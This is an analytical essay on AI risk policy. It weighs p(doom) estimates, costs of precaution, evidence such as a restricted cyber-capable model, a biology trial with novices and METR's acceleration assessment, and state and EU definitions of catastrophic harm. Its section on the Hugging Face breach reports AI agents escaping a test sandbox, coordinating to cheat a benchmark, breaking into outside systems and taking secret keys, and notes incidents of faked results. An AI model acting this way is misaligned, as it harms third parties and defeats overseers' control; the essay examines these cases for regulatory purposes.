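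Kapoor and Narayanan's own writing also contains the best evidence against relying on resilience. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes a 2019 report, from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year, or roughly $8 billion to $16 billion if applied to the whole world. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations and, even after COVID-19, funded only a fraction of what was needed. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that voters reward politicians for relief and give them little credit for preparation. Markets don't fill the gap either, because they are bad at pricing rare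 disasters.

Resilience also needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the government must get better at ordinary policymaking. They may be right, but the need for improvement is a weak reason to expect resilience to be built in time. Supporters of an exception face a related problem: a government that cannot organise disease surveillance may not run a licensing system well.

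### Whether AI is a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI with electricity and the internet. They called it "normal" because they expected people to remain in control of it and institutions to adapt over decades. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises the essay and accepts much of its history, agreeing that earlier technologies also produced bubbles, destroyed jobs and went through a dangerous period before regulation caught up. He argues, however, that none of them could improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives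 a 60 percent chance that AI will be building better versions of itself by 2028.

Part of Thompson's argument is that AI's risks are emergent, meaning that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developers planning or even knowing about them. He thinks this makes AI abnormal and justifies extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society has already absorbed tools with superhuman abilities, such as fuzzers, and that Thompson does not say where his restrictions would stop.

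Emergence weakens resilience where a defence has to match a particular attack, because nobody can prepare a patch for an unknown flaw. It weakens general measures such as backups and disease surveillance much less. Emergence also makes a narrow exception harder to draft, since a legislature cannot list dangers that nobody has discovered. It most directly supports testing models before release, which could reveal emergent abilities while the developer can still hold the model back.

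### Can anyone estimate the probability of catastrophe?

The case for burdensome restrictions also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the available estimates of existential risk are guesses, and that governments should not restrict people based on them.

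Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group known as a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but these provide almost no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

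A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and the behaviour of governments, and no tested theory covers either.

Forecasters then have only their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. The most careful exercise Kapoor and Narayanan know of was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 percent to 12 percent.

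AI industry leaders have given their own estimates of the probability of doom, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, published his. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported a much higher estimate from a small group of forecasters. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) described a new project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

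| Forecaster | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | Death of most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
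| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | About a billion deaths | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and deadlines, but the two medians from the 2022 tournament are for the same question and still differ by a factor of eight. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

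A forecaster's record does not help much in judging their estimates of rare events, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating them. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report a figure at the high end of their range.

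Kapoor and Narayanan republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. The forecasting project that Harford describes is an improvement in one respect, because it also covers smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and people can check those forecasts against what happens. Forecasters would still need a theory to estimate the risk of extinction from the risk of smaller disasters.

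Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how, in 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not. No similar calculation exists for loss of control over AI, so the example is more useful as a standard for AI researchers than as reassurance.

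In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm object to the focus on extinction as well as to the probability estimates. They discuss a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few working warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A government wants to prevent that war whether or not anyone would survive it. The two critics would rather examine how people might misuse AI and what could stop them at each step. Their criticism weakens the case for an existential-risk exception more than the case for a catastrophic-misuse exception, and Ball could accept most of it.

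### Whether uncertainty makes the risk small

An unreliable estimate may be too low as easily as too high. One reader replied to Kapoor and Narayanan that if the risk is so uncertain, they cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or likely to increase the risk. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* treats p(doom) figures as statements of personal confidence, but says that even minuscule odds deserve discussion when the consequences are so large.

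The reply is correct but limited. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk of extinction is zero and gives a 1 percent weight to the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the risk at 99.99 percent. The weighted average is about 1 percent, more than twice the superforecasters' median. Being nearly certain that the pessimists are wrong therefore does not make the risk negligible. But one extreme forecast determines almost the whole result in this example, and nobody has a method for deciding whether it deserves a weight of 1 percent or one in a million.

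In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania pointed out that forecasters who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may expect governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, their forecasts don't show that regulation is unnecessary.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They think a democratic government must justify such limits with reasons the public can examine, and that an unexplained risk estimate is not such a reason. This is a good objection to restricting open-weight models on the basis of a 10 percent figure from a survey. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would limit freedom very little and produce some of the missing evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

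### Precaution has victims too

Restricting AI can also lead to deaths. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes "effective accelerationists", who want faster AI development because they expect it to advance medicine and raise living standards. If AI helped discover a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed the drug by six months would result in 25,000 deaths. Politicians would find these deaths easy to ignore because nobody would know who the victims were.

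Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm excessive regulation can do. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock say that regulation made it too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. They also note that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. A government can strictly control nuclear weapons without overregulating power stations, and supporters of an exception say they want to regulate only the AI equivalent of the weapons. This is difficult because the same general-purpose model may be able to help develop both a vaccine and a weapon.

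Restrictions can also weaken defences. The United States once limited exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing the government a way to read private messages, because criminals could use encryption too. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and commerce. A rule that kept advanced models from hospitals as well as hackers could repeat the mistake. Giving defenders access first would avoid some of the damage, but small hospitals and schools are unlikely to be among the first to receive it.

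Because of these costs, Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, including precaution itself. A regulator who had to prove every action safe could not ban advanced AI, because nobody could prove that the resulting delay in medical treatments would do no serious harm.

The most common objection in Washington is that the United States would lose ground to China. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit if all slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone falls behind. Winter and Bullock argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so restricting it in democracies might not reduce the long-term risk at all.

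The objection is strong against a halt in development by the United States alone. It is weaker against measures that take little time, such as publishing a safety plan. Competition with China is also a reason for stronger security, since a lead is worth less if Chinese spies can copy the best American models. The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that winning the race is better than losing it. If American developers had good reason to think their next system would escape their control, building it first would not help the United States, whatever China did. Most people who cite China do not believe this is the situation, so the disagreement about competition is partly about loss of control.

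### Preparing now and restricting later

Winter and Bullock take a middle position. They think governments will probably regulate powerful AI eventually, but would do it badly today because lawmakers are poor at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. But a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will also fail, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years.

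They would therefore start building the government's capacity immediately. Besides reporting duties and whistleblower protection, they want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis and more money. They also want the government to write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft and to create a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. The burden on companies would be small. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, since abandoned, that they estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

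The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money on a measure if the other 5 percent offered some improvement in how society handles transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This reasoning has the same weakness as the calculations about extinction, because large enough stakes can justify almost any expense. Still, a mistake would cost taxpayers money without interfering much with research.

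Critics worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected officials to supervise the agency. They also do not propose expanding emergency powers, because they think the government has already abused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic.

A more serious problem is that governments might not be able to restrict AI quickly once they decided to. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, and they use this to argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal replacement exists. The same figure counts against their own plan, because an option is useful only if someone can use it in time, and Congress might still be debating when the danger arrived. Their partial answer is to write rules in advance that take effect only after a specified event. Such rules, like mandatory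 reporting, are already exceptions, so the middle position differs from Ball's mainly in how much restraint it would impose and when.

### What would settle the disagreement

Opponents of an exception can make their case without proving that the risk is small, but they have to show that other defences will be ready before dangerous abilities spread. Listing measures that would work if funded is not enough. Their case would be much stronger with evidence that hospitals and power companies were repairing security flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, or with DNA screening that was hard for a determined buyer to avoid. They would also need to explain how to deal with loss of control inside an AI company, because vaccines and patched hospital software would not prevent the first failure there.

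Supporters of an exception have to show that a specific restraint would affect the models attackers are likely to use, and would delay those attackers long enough for defenders to benefit. For loss of control, they need evidence that the required tests or safeguards make a developer's systems easier to contain. In both cases, they have to explain how the harm would happen in a way that people can examine without first agreeing on p(doom). If they want the United States to halt development alone, they also have to explain why that would make the world safer while China keeps working on the same technology.

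## Judging the evidence that a severe risk is present

A regulator who distrusts p(doom) needs other evidence, and by late 2026 there was a fair amount: a model that its developer would not release to the public, a laboratory trial with novices, a break-in by AI agents, and an outside assessment of how fast one company's models were improving. None of these was a catastrophe, and linking them to catastrophic risk requires further assumptions, so much of the regulator's work is to separate measurements from inferences.

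### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, mainly by how much a regulator still has to infer.

| Evidence | What people have observed | What a regulator still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The opinions of experts or staff | Whether the danger exists at all |
| Capability test | How well a model does on set tasks | Whether anyone could use that ability to cause harm |
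| Controlled trial | How people with a model perform against a similar group without it | Whether the result holds for newer models and real attackers |
| Near miss | A dangerous event that stopped short of severe harm | How often such events happen, and whether a worse one is likely |
| Actual harm | The damage | Whether it will happen again, and what would prevent it |

Forecasts rank lowest as evidence partly because they can prove inaccurate when tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), experts and superforecasters expected 12 percent of novices to complete a set of laboratory tasks with the internet alone, and 27 percent with both the internet and AI models. In the experiment, 6.6 percent of the first group and 5.2 percent of the second succeeded.

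People's estimates of their own productivity are also weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. By October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's actual speed-up was about twofold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

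Capability tests are more useful because other people can repeat them, but they usually leave out the human attacker and the physical world. A controlled trial includes some of what they omit. A near miss shows that an event of its kind can happen, but a single event can't establish how often such events occur, and it usually has several causes. Actual harm is the strongest evidence, but it is also what regulators of catastrophic risks are trying to prevent.

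The ranking can mislead a regulator who applies it mechanically, because a careful trial of an obsolete model may reveal less about present danger than a crude test of the current one. It also matters who controls the evidence. In three of the four cases here, an AI company decided what outsiders could see, and companies have reasons both to hide danger and to exaggerate their products' power.

### Cyber misuse and the restricted release of Mythos

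Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organisations. It is a general-purpose model, but the company called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, the first time it had published a model card without making the model commercially available.

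The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing, a consortium formed to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. mythos.one, a personal website about the model, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. It also reports more than 40 further organisations and $100 million in usage credits. The most visible official response was the urgent meeting with bank leaders. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction and noted that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

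Only those flaws were measured. A software maker can check whether a reported flaw is real, so this evidence is better than a benchmark score. But a count of flaws doesn't establish the inference that criminals with the same model could have caused a disaster before anyone repaired the software. Many flaws are hard to use in practice, and an attacker still has to choose a target, get in and do damage that backups cannot undo.

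Sceptics have also questioned the size of the jump. Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its progress look greater than it is. Fuzzers ended up helping defenders more than attackers, which is another reason for caution. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in being known for building something too powerful to sell, though this is weaker evidence because it gave up immediate sales of the model.

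The restriction did not last long. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released two models of the same class on June 9. Fable 5, which is open to the public, passes high-risk requests to an older model, while trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months over the general public, plus whatever protection the safeguards still provide. That is enough time to repair a browser, which updates itself, but very little for a hospital that needs six months to make repairs.

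The Mythos episode mainly supports better ordinary security, especially faster repairs. It also gives some support to a narrow exception, because the restriction was voluntary and a less careful developer could have released a similar model immediately. Requiring developers to test models for hacking ability and warn defenders before release would address that gap without a general licensing system.

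Several facts would change the assessment. If the Glasswing partners had fixed most of the serious flaws by June, and small institutions had installed the fixes, a short voluntary delay would look adequate. If the fixes were still uninstalled, a longer delay might help, but so would money for the institutions. If anyone could find most of the same flaws with models that are free to download, withholding Mythos achieved little, and a law requiring other American companies to do the same would also achieve little.

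### Biological misuse and the trial with novices

The evidence for biology includes a controlled experiment that is large by the standards of the field. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Both groups first received four hours of training in using AI models.

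For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocol, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to request. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

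Four people with AI models did, compared with five without them, a difference far too small to be meaningful. No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. It completed more of the intermediate steps too, 21 of the 22 tracked. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

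Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. An average effect much larger than 2.62 is therefore unlikely for these models and users.

The main result is weaker evidence than it appears because so few people succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI could have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and the trial would probably have missed it. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting such an effect would take roughly 450 people in each group, six times as many as took part.

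The trial's design makes the result hard to apply to a real attack. An attack would be harder than the test because the attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. But the participants were ordinary volunteers, many of whom used the models clumsily, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, but the trial tested nobody with those skills.

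The study's greatest limitation is its age. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last weeks. By December 2026, several generations of stronger models had replaced these models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, and argue that biosecurity policy needs repeated testing because the models keep changing.

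The trial alone supports neither an exception nor a confident decision against one. It is a good reason to doubt claims that mid-2025 chatbots had enabled any beginner to make biological weapons, and to distrust high scores on written biology tests as a measure of practical danger. It does not settle what current models can do. A larger trial with 2026 models would help most, particularly if it included people with some laboratory training. A large effect would strengthen the case for testing models' biological ability before release. Another null result, from enough participants to be informative, would favour concentrating on DNA screening and disease surveillance. Legislators would still need a rough estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, because making success 1.4 times as likely adds little risk if almost nobody tries.

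### Loss of control and the Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing them on a benchmark of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

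OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype, and roughly 5 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The break-in took place within a week, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers traced its origins to May 7, more than two months earlier.

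The damage was modest, and on Apollo Research's scale the incident was only a deviation. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents reached, among other things, five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. The agents also used four accounts on other services. At OpenAI they obtained secret keys, and some of the company's internal data was exposed on the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

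OpenAI deactivated the prototype, which it had never meant to release, and restricted researchers' access to it. It tightened controls on its research systems, accepting slower research, and promised stronger monitoring of internal tests. It also helped Hugging Face investigate and told the maker of the affected software about the flaws OpenAI's models had found.

People disagree about what went wrong. On one view, OpenAI ran a badly designed test in which it told capable models to look for advanced attacks, lowered their safeguards and failed to watch them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that some of the problems could not be solved honestly, so the agents had an incentive to cheat. Dubach stresses that the model was only one part of the system involved in the incident, along with tools, permissions, network paths and monitoring.

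Anthropic's experience partly supports this view. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that a miscommunication had left the test environment open to the internet in 141,006 cases. In three of them, a Claude model hacked into real companies that it at first took to be part of the exercise. It stopped in one case after recognising that the target was real, but carried on in the other two. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three.

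OpenAI's incident is harder to explain that way. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face or to organise into a group. Mowshowitz thinks the alignment failure matters more than the faulty infrastructure, because a model that tries to attack a target it should know is real has already failed, whether or not the attack succeeds. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

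Cotra's percentage is a forecast and should be weighed as one. In the transcripts of their reasoning, the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nothing in those findings suggests a plan to gain lasting power. But a system can do great damage while pursuing a trivial goal, and these agents had the three ingredients of loss of control: hacking ability, a willingness to break rules, and an opportunity to act. The victim went to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, which makes it hard to believe that the affair was marketing, as some people have claimed.

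A regulator should take the investigation's limits seriously. OpenAI confined it to one week of activity and excluded the question of whether its safeguards had worked. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze them. METR's chief scientist said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

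This near miss supports both better ordinary security and a mild exception to light-touch governance. Better isolation and constant monitoring would have made the breach much less likely, and Hugging Face can probably get compensation under existing law. But existing law was much less useful for finding out what had happened, since reporting such incidents was still voluntary. Members of Congress cited this gap when they backed new bills. A duty to report serious containment failures and admit independent investigators would fill it. The duty would have to cover internal testing, because a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered this prototype.

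The incident is also better evidence about cyber misuse than the Mythos announcement. OpenAI concluded that abilities previously seen in tests carry over to real systems. If a criminal had directed those agents, Hugging Face would have faced an equally skilled attack with a worse purpose.

A root-cause investigation could show whether stronger restraint is justified. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The case for ordinary security would be stronger if the prototype behaved well once it had solvable tasks and normal safeguards. If it kept breaking out under those conditions, or resisted shutdown, a regulator would have much better grounds for limiting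 the internal use of such models until developers could contain them.

### Acceleration and METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster AI research is a different sort of threat because its harm would be indirect. AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would speed up the research further, until dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has tested for them. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a system designs its own successor without human help.

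METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on training compute, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

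METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The measured part of this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a guess with a lot of uncertainty.

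The measured part has weaknesses too. Different ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on research that is harder to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, the result exceeded what some informed people had predicted. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

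Predicting that the acceleration will continue requires a further inference. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project. Staff told METR that AI was helping human researchers more than it was making discoveries alone, although there were signs that this would change.

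Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is respectable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on a very important question.

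A faster pace of AI research does not show that present models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has, but she had not seen the redacted evidence.

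If the pace of progress really has doubled, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after four years' worth of advances at the old rate. This supports an exception that requires leading developers to give regulators confidential information about the pace of their research. Officials could then read what METR had to leave out, while companies kept their trade secrets from competitors. Congress could also subpoena the full assessment without passing a new law, as Mowshowitz recommends. But a subpoena obtains one report from one company, and a regulator would need the same figures from every leading developer at regular intervals.

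METR's findings are a poor basis for limiting development itself. The case for limits would be much stronger if similar measurements at OpenAI and Google showed the same doubling, AI systems began to make major research advances on their own, and safety testing was falling behind. If growth slowed again, or the gains turned out to be limited to easily checked tasks, the burden of reporting would still be small enough to justify keeping it, but there would be little reason to go beyond it.

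## Defining catastrophic harm in law

Legislators who find the evidence strong enough to justify an exception must then define which harms it covers. In existing laws, this definition determines which dangers developers must assess in their safety plans and which accidents they must report. A definition that is too broad can turn a narrow exception into general regulation, but narrowing it too far can exclude the disaster its drafters had in mind.

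An early California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), dealt with "critical harm", but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which uses the term "catastrophic risk". New York's legislature wrote its own definition of critical harm in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul then obtained amendments, and the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has SB 53's definition. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's legal alert, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three versions "virtually identical". All three laws will be in effect from January 2027.

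The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This wording predates the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation. A voluntary Code of Practice names specific risks companies should assess.

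| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | "Mass casualties" or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Significant impact"; no number |
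| **Single event** | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| **Causes** | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and four types of crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Open list; the Code names CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
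| **Model's role** | Caused or materially enabled the harm | The same, with a further test if a human inflicts the harm | Developer's activity materially contributes | Risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| **Main exclusions** | Publicly accessible information; immaterial role in other software | None in the definition | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; immaterial role in other software; lost share value | None in the definition |

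In SB 53 and its copies, a harm must both reach the minimum size and come from a listed cause. Summaries sometimes obscure this requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, for example, lists the minimum size and the three causes as if they were four alternatives. On that reading, any model that escaped its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could do only minor damage.

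### How large the harm must be

Any numeric threshold is arbitrary for cases close to it. SB 53 would not treat an attack that killed 50 people and destroyed $999 million of property as catastrophic, because the harm meets neither threshold and the law does not combine deaths with property damage. The same attack would count as catastrophic if it killed 51 people.

The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The definition puts 51 serious injuries in the same class as human extinction, and Ball's imagined $5 trillion cyberattack would do 5,000 times the $1 billion minimum in damage. A legislature that wanted stricter rules for existential risk would have to define it separately, which none of these state laws does.

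SB 53 includes intangible property in its definition, so stolen trade secrets could count toward its $1 billion damage threshold, but a fall in share prices does not. The threshold is fixed, whereas SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation every year. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so SB 53's definition will slowly widen unless the legislature revises it.

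The numbers leave the definition imprecise because they describe only the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on that scale, but the statute sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. A developer who estimates a one in 10,000 chance per year of a $2 billion attack cannot tell from the text whether that risk qualifies.

### One incident or many

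Suppose that unsupervised AI agents steal $1,000 from each of two million bank customers over a year, for a total of $2 billion. The RAISE Act as passed would probably have covered this, because it set no limit on how losses could accumulate. But SB 53 requires the damage to arise from a "single incident", which it does not define. A court might see one incident if a single program carried out all the thefts, and two million if many unconnected programs did.

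Under the single-incident rule, the light-touch regime handles harm that builds up through many small cases, and it can often correct that harm before the total becomes enormous. The rule is harder to defend when the small cases stay hidden or each loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

### Which causes count

A closed list of causes does more than the numeric threshold to keep an exception narrow and to stop "catastrophic" from coming to mean "very bad". SB 53 excludes job losses, biased hiring software and election disinformation, whatever their scale, unless they involve one of its three listed causes.

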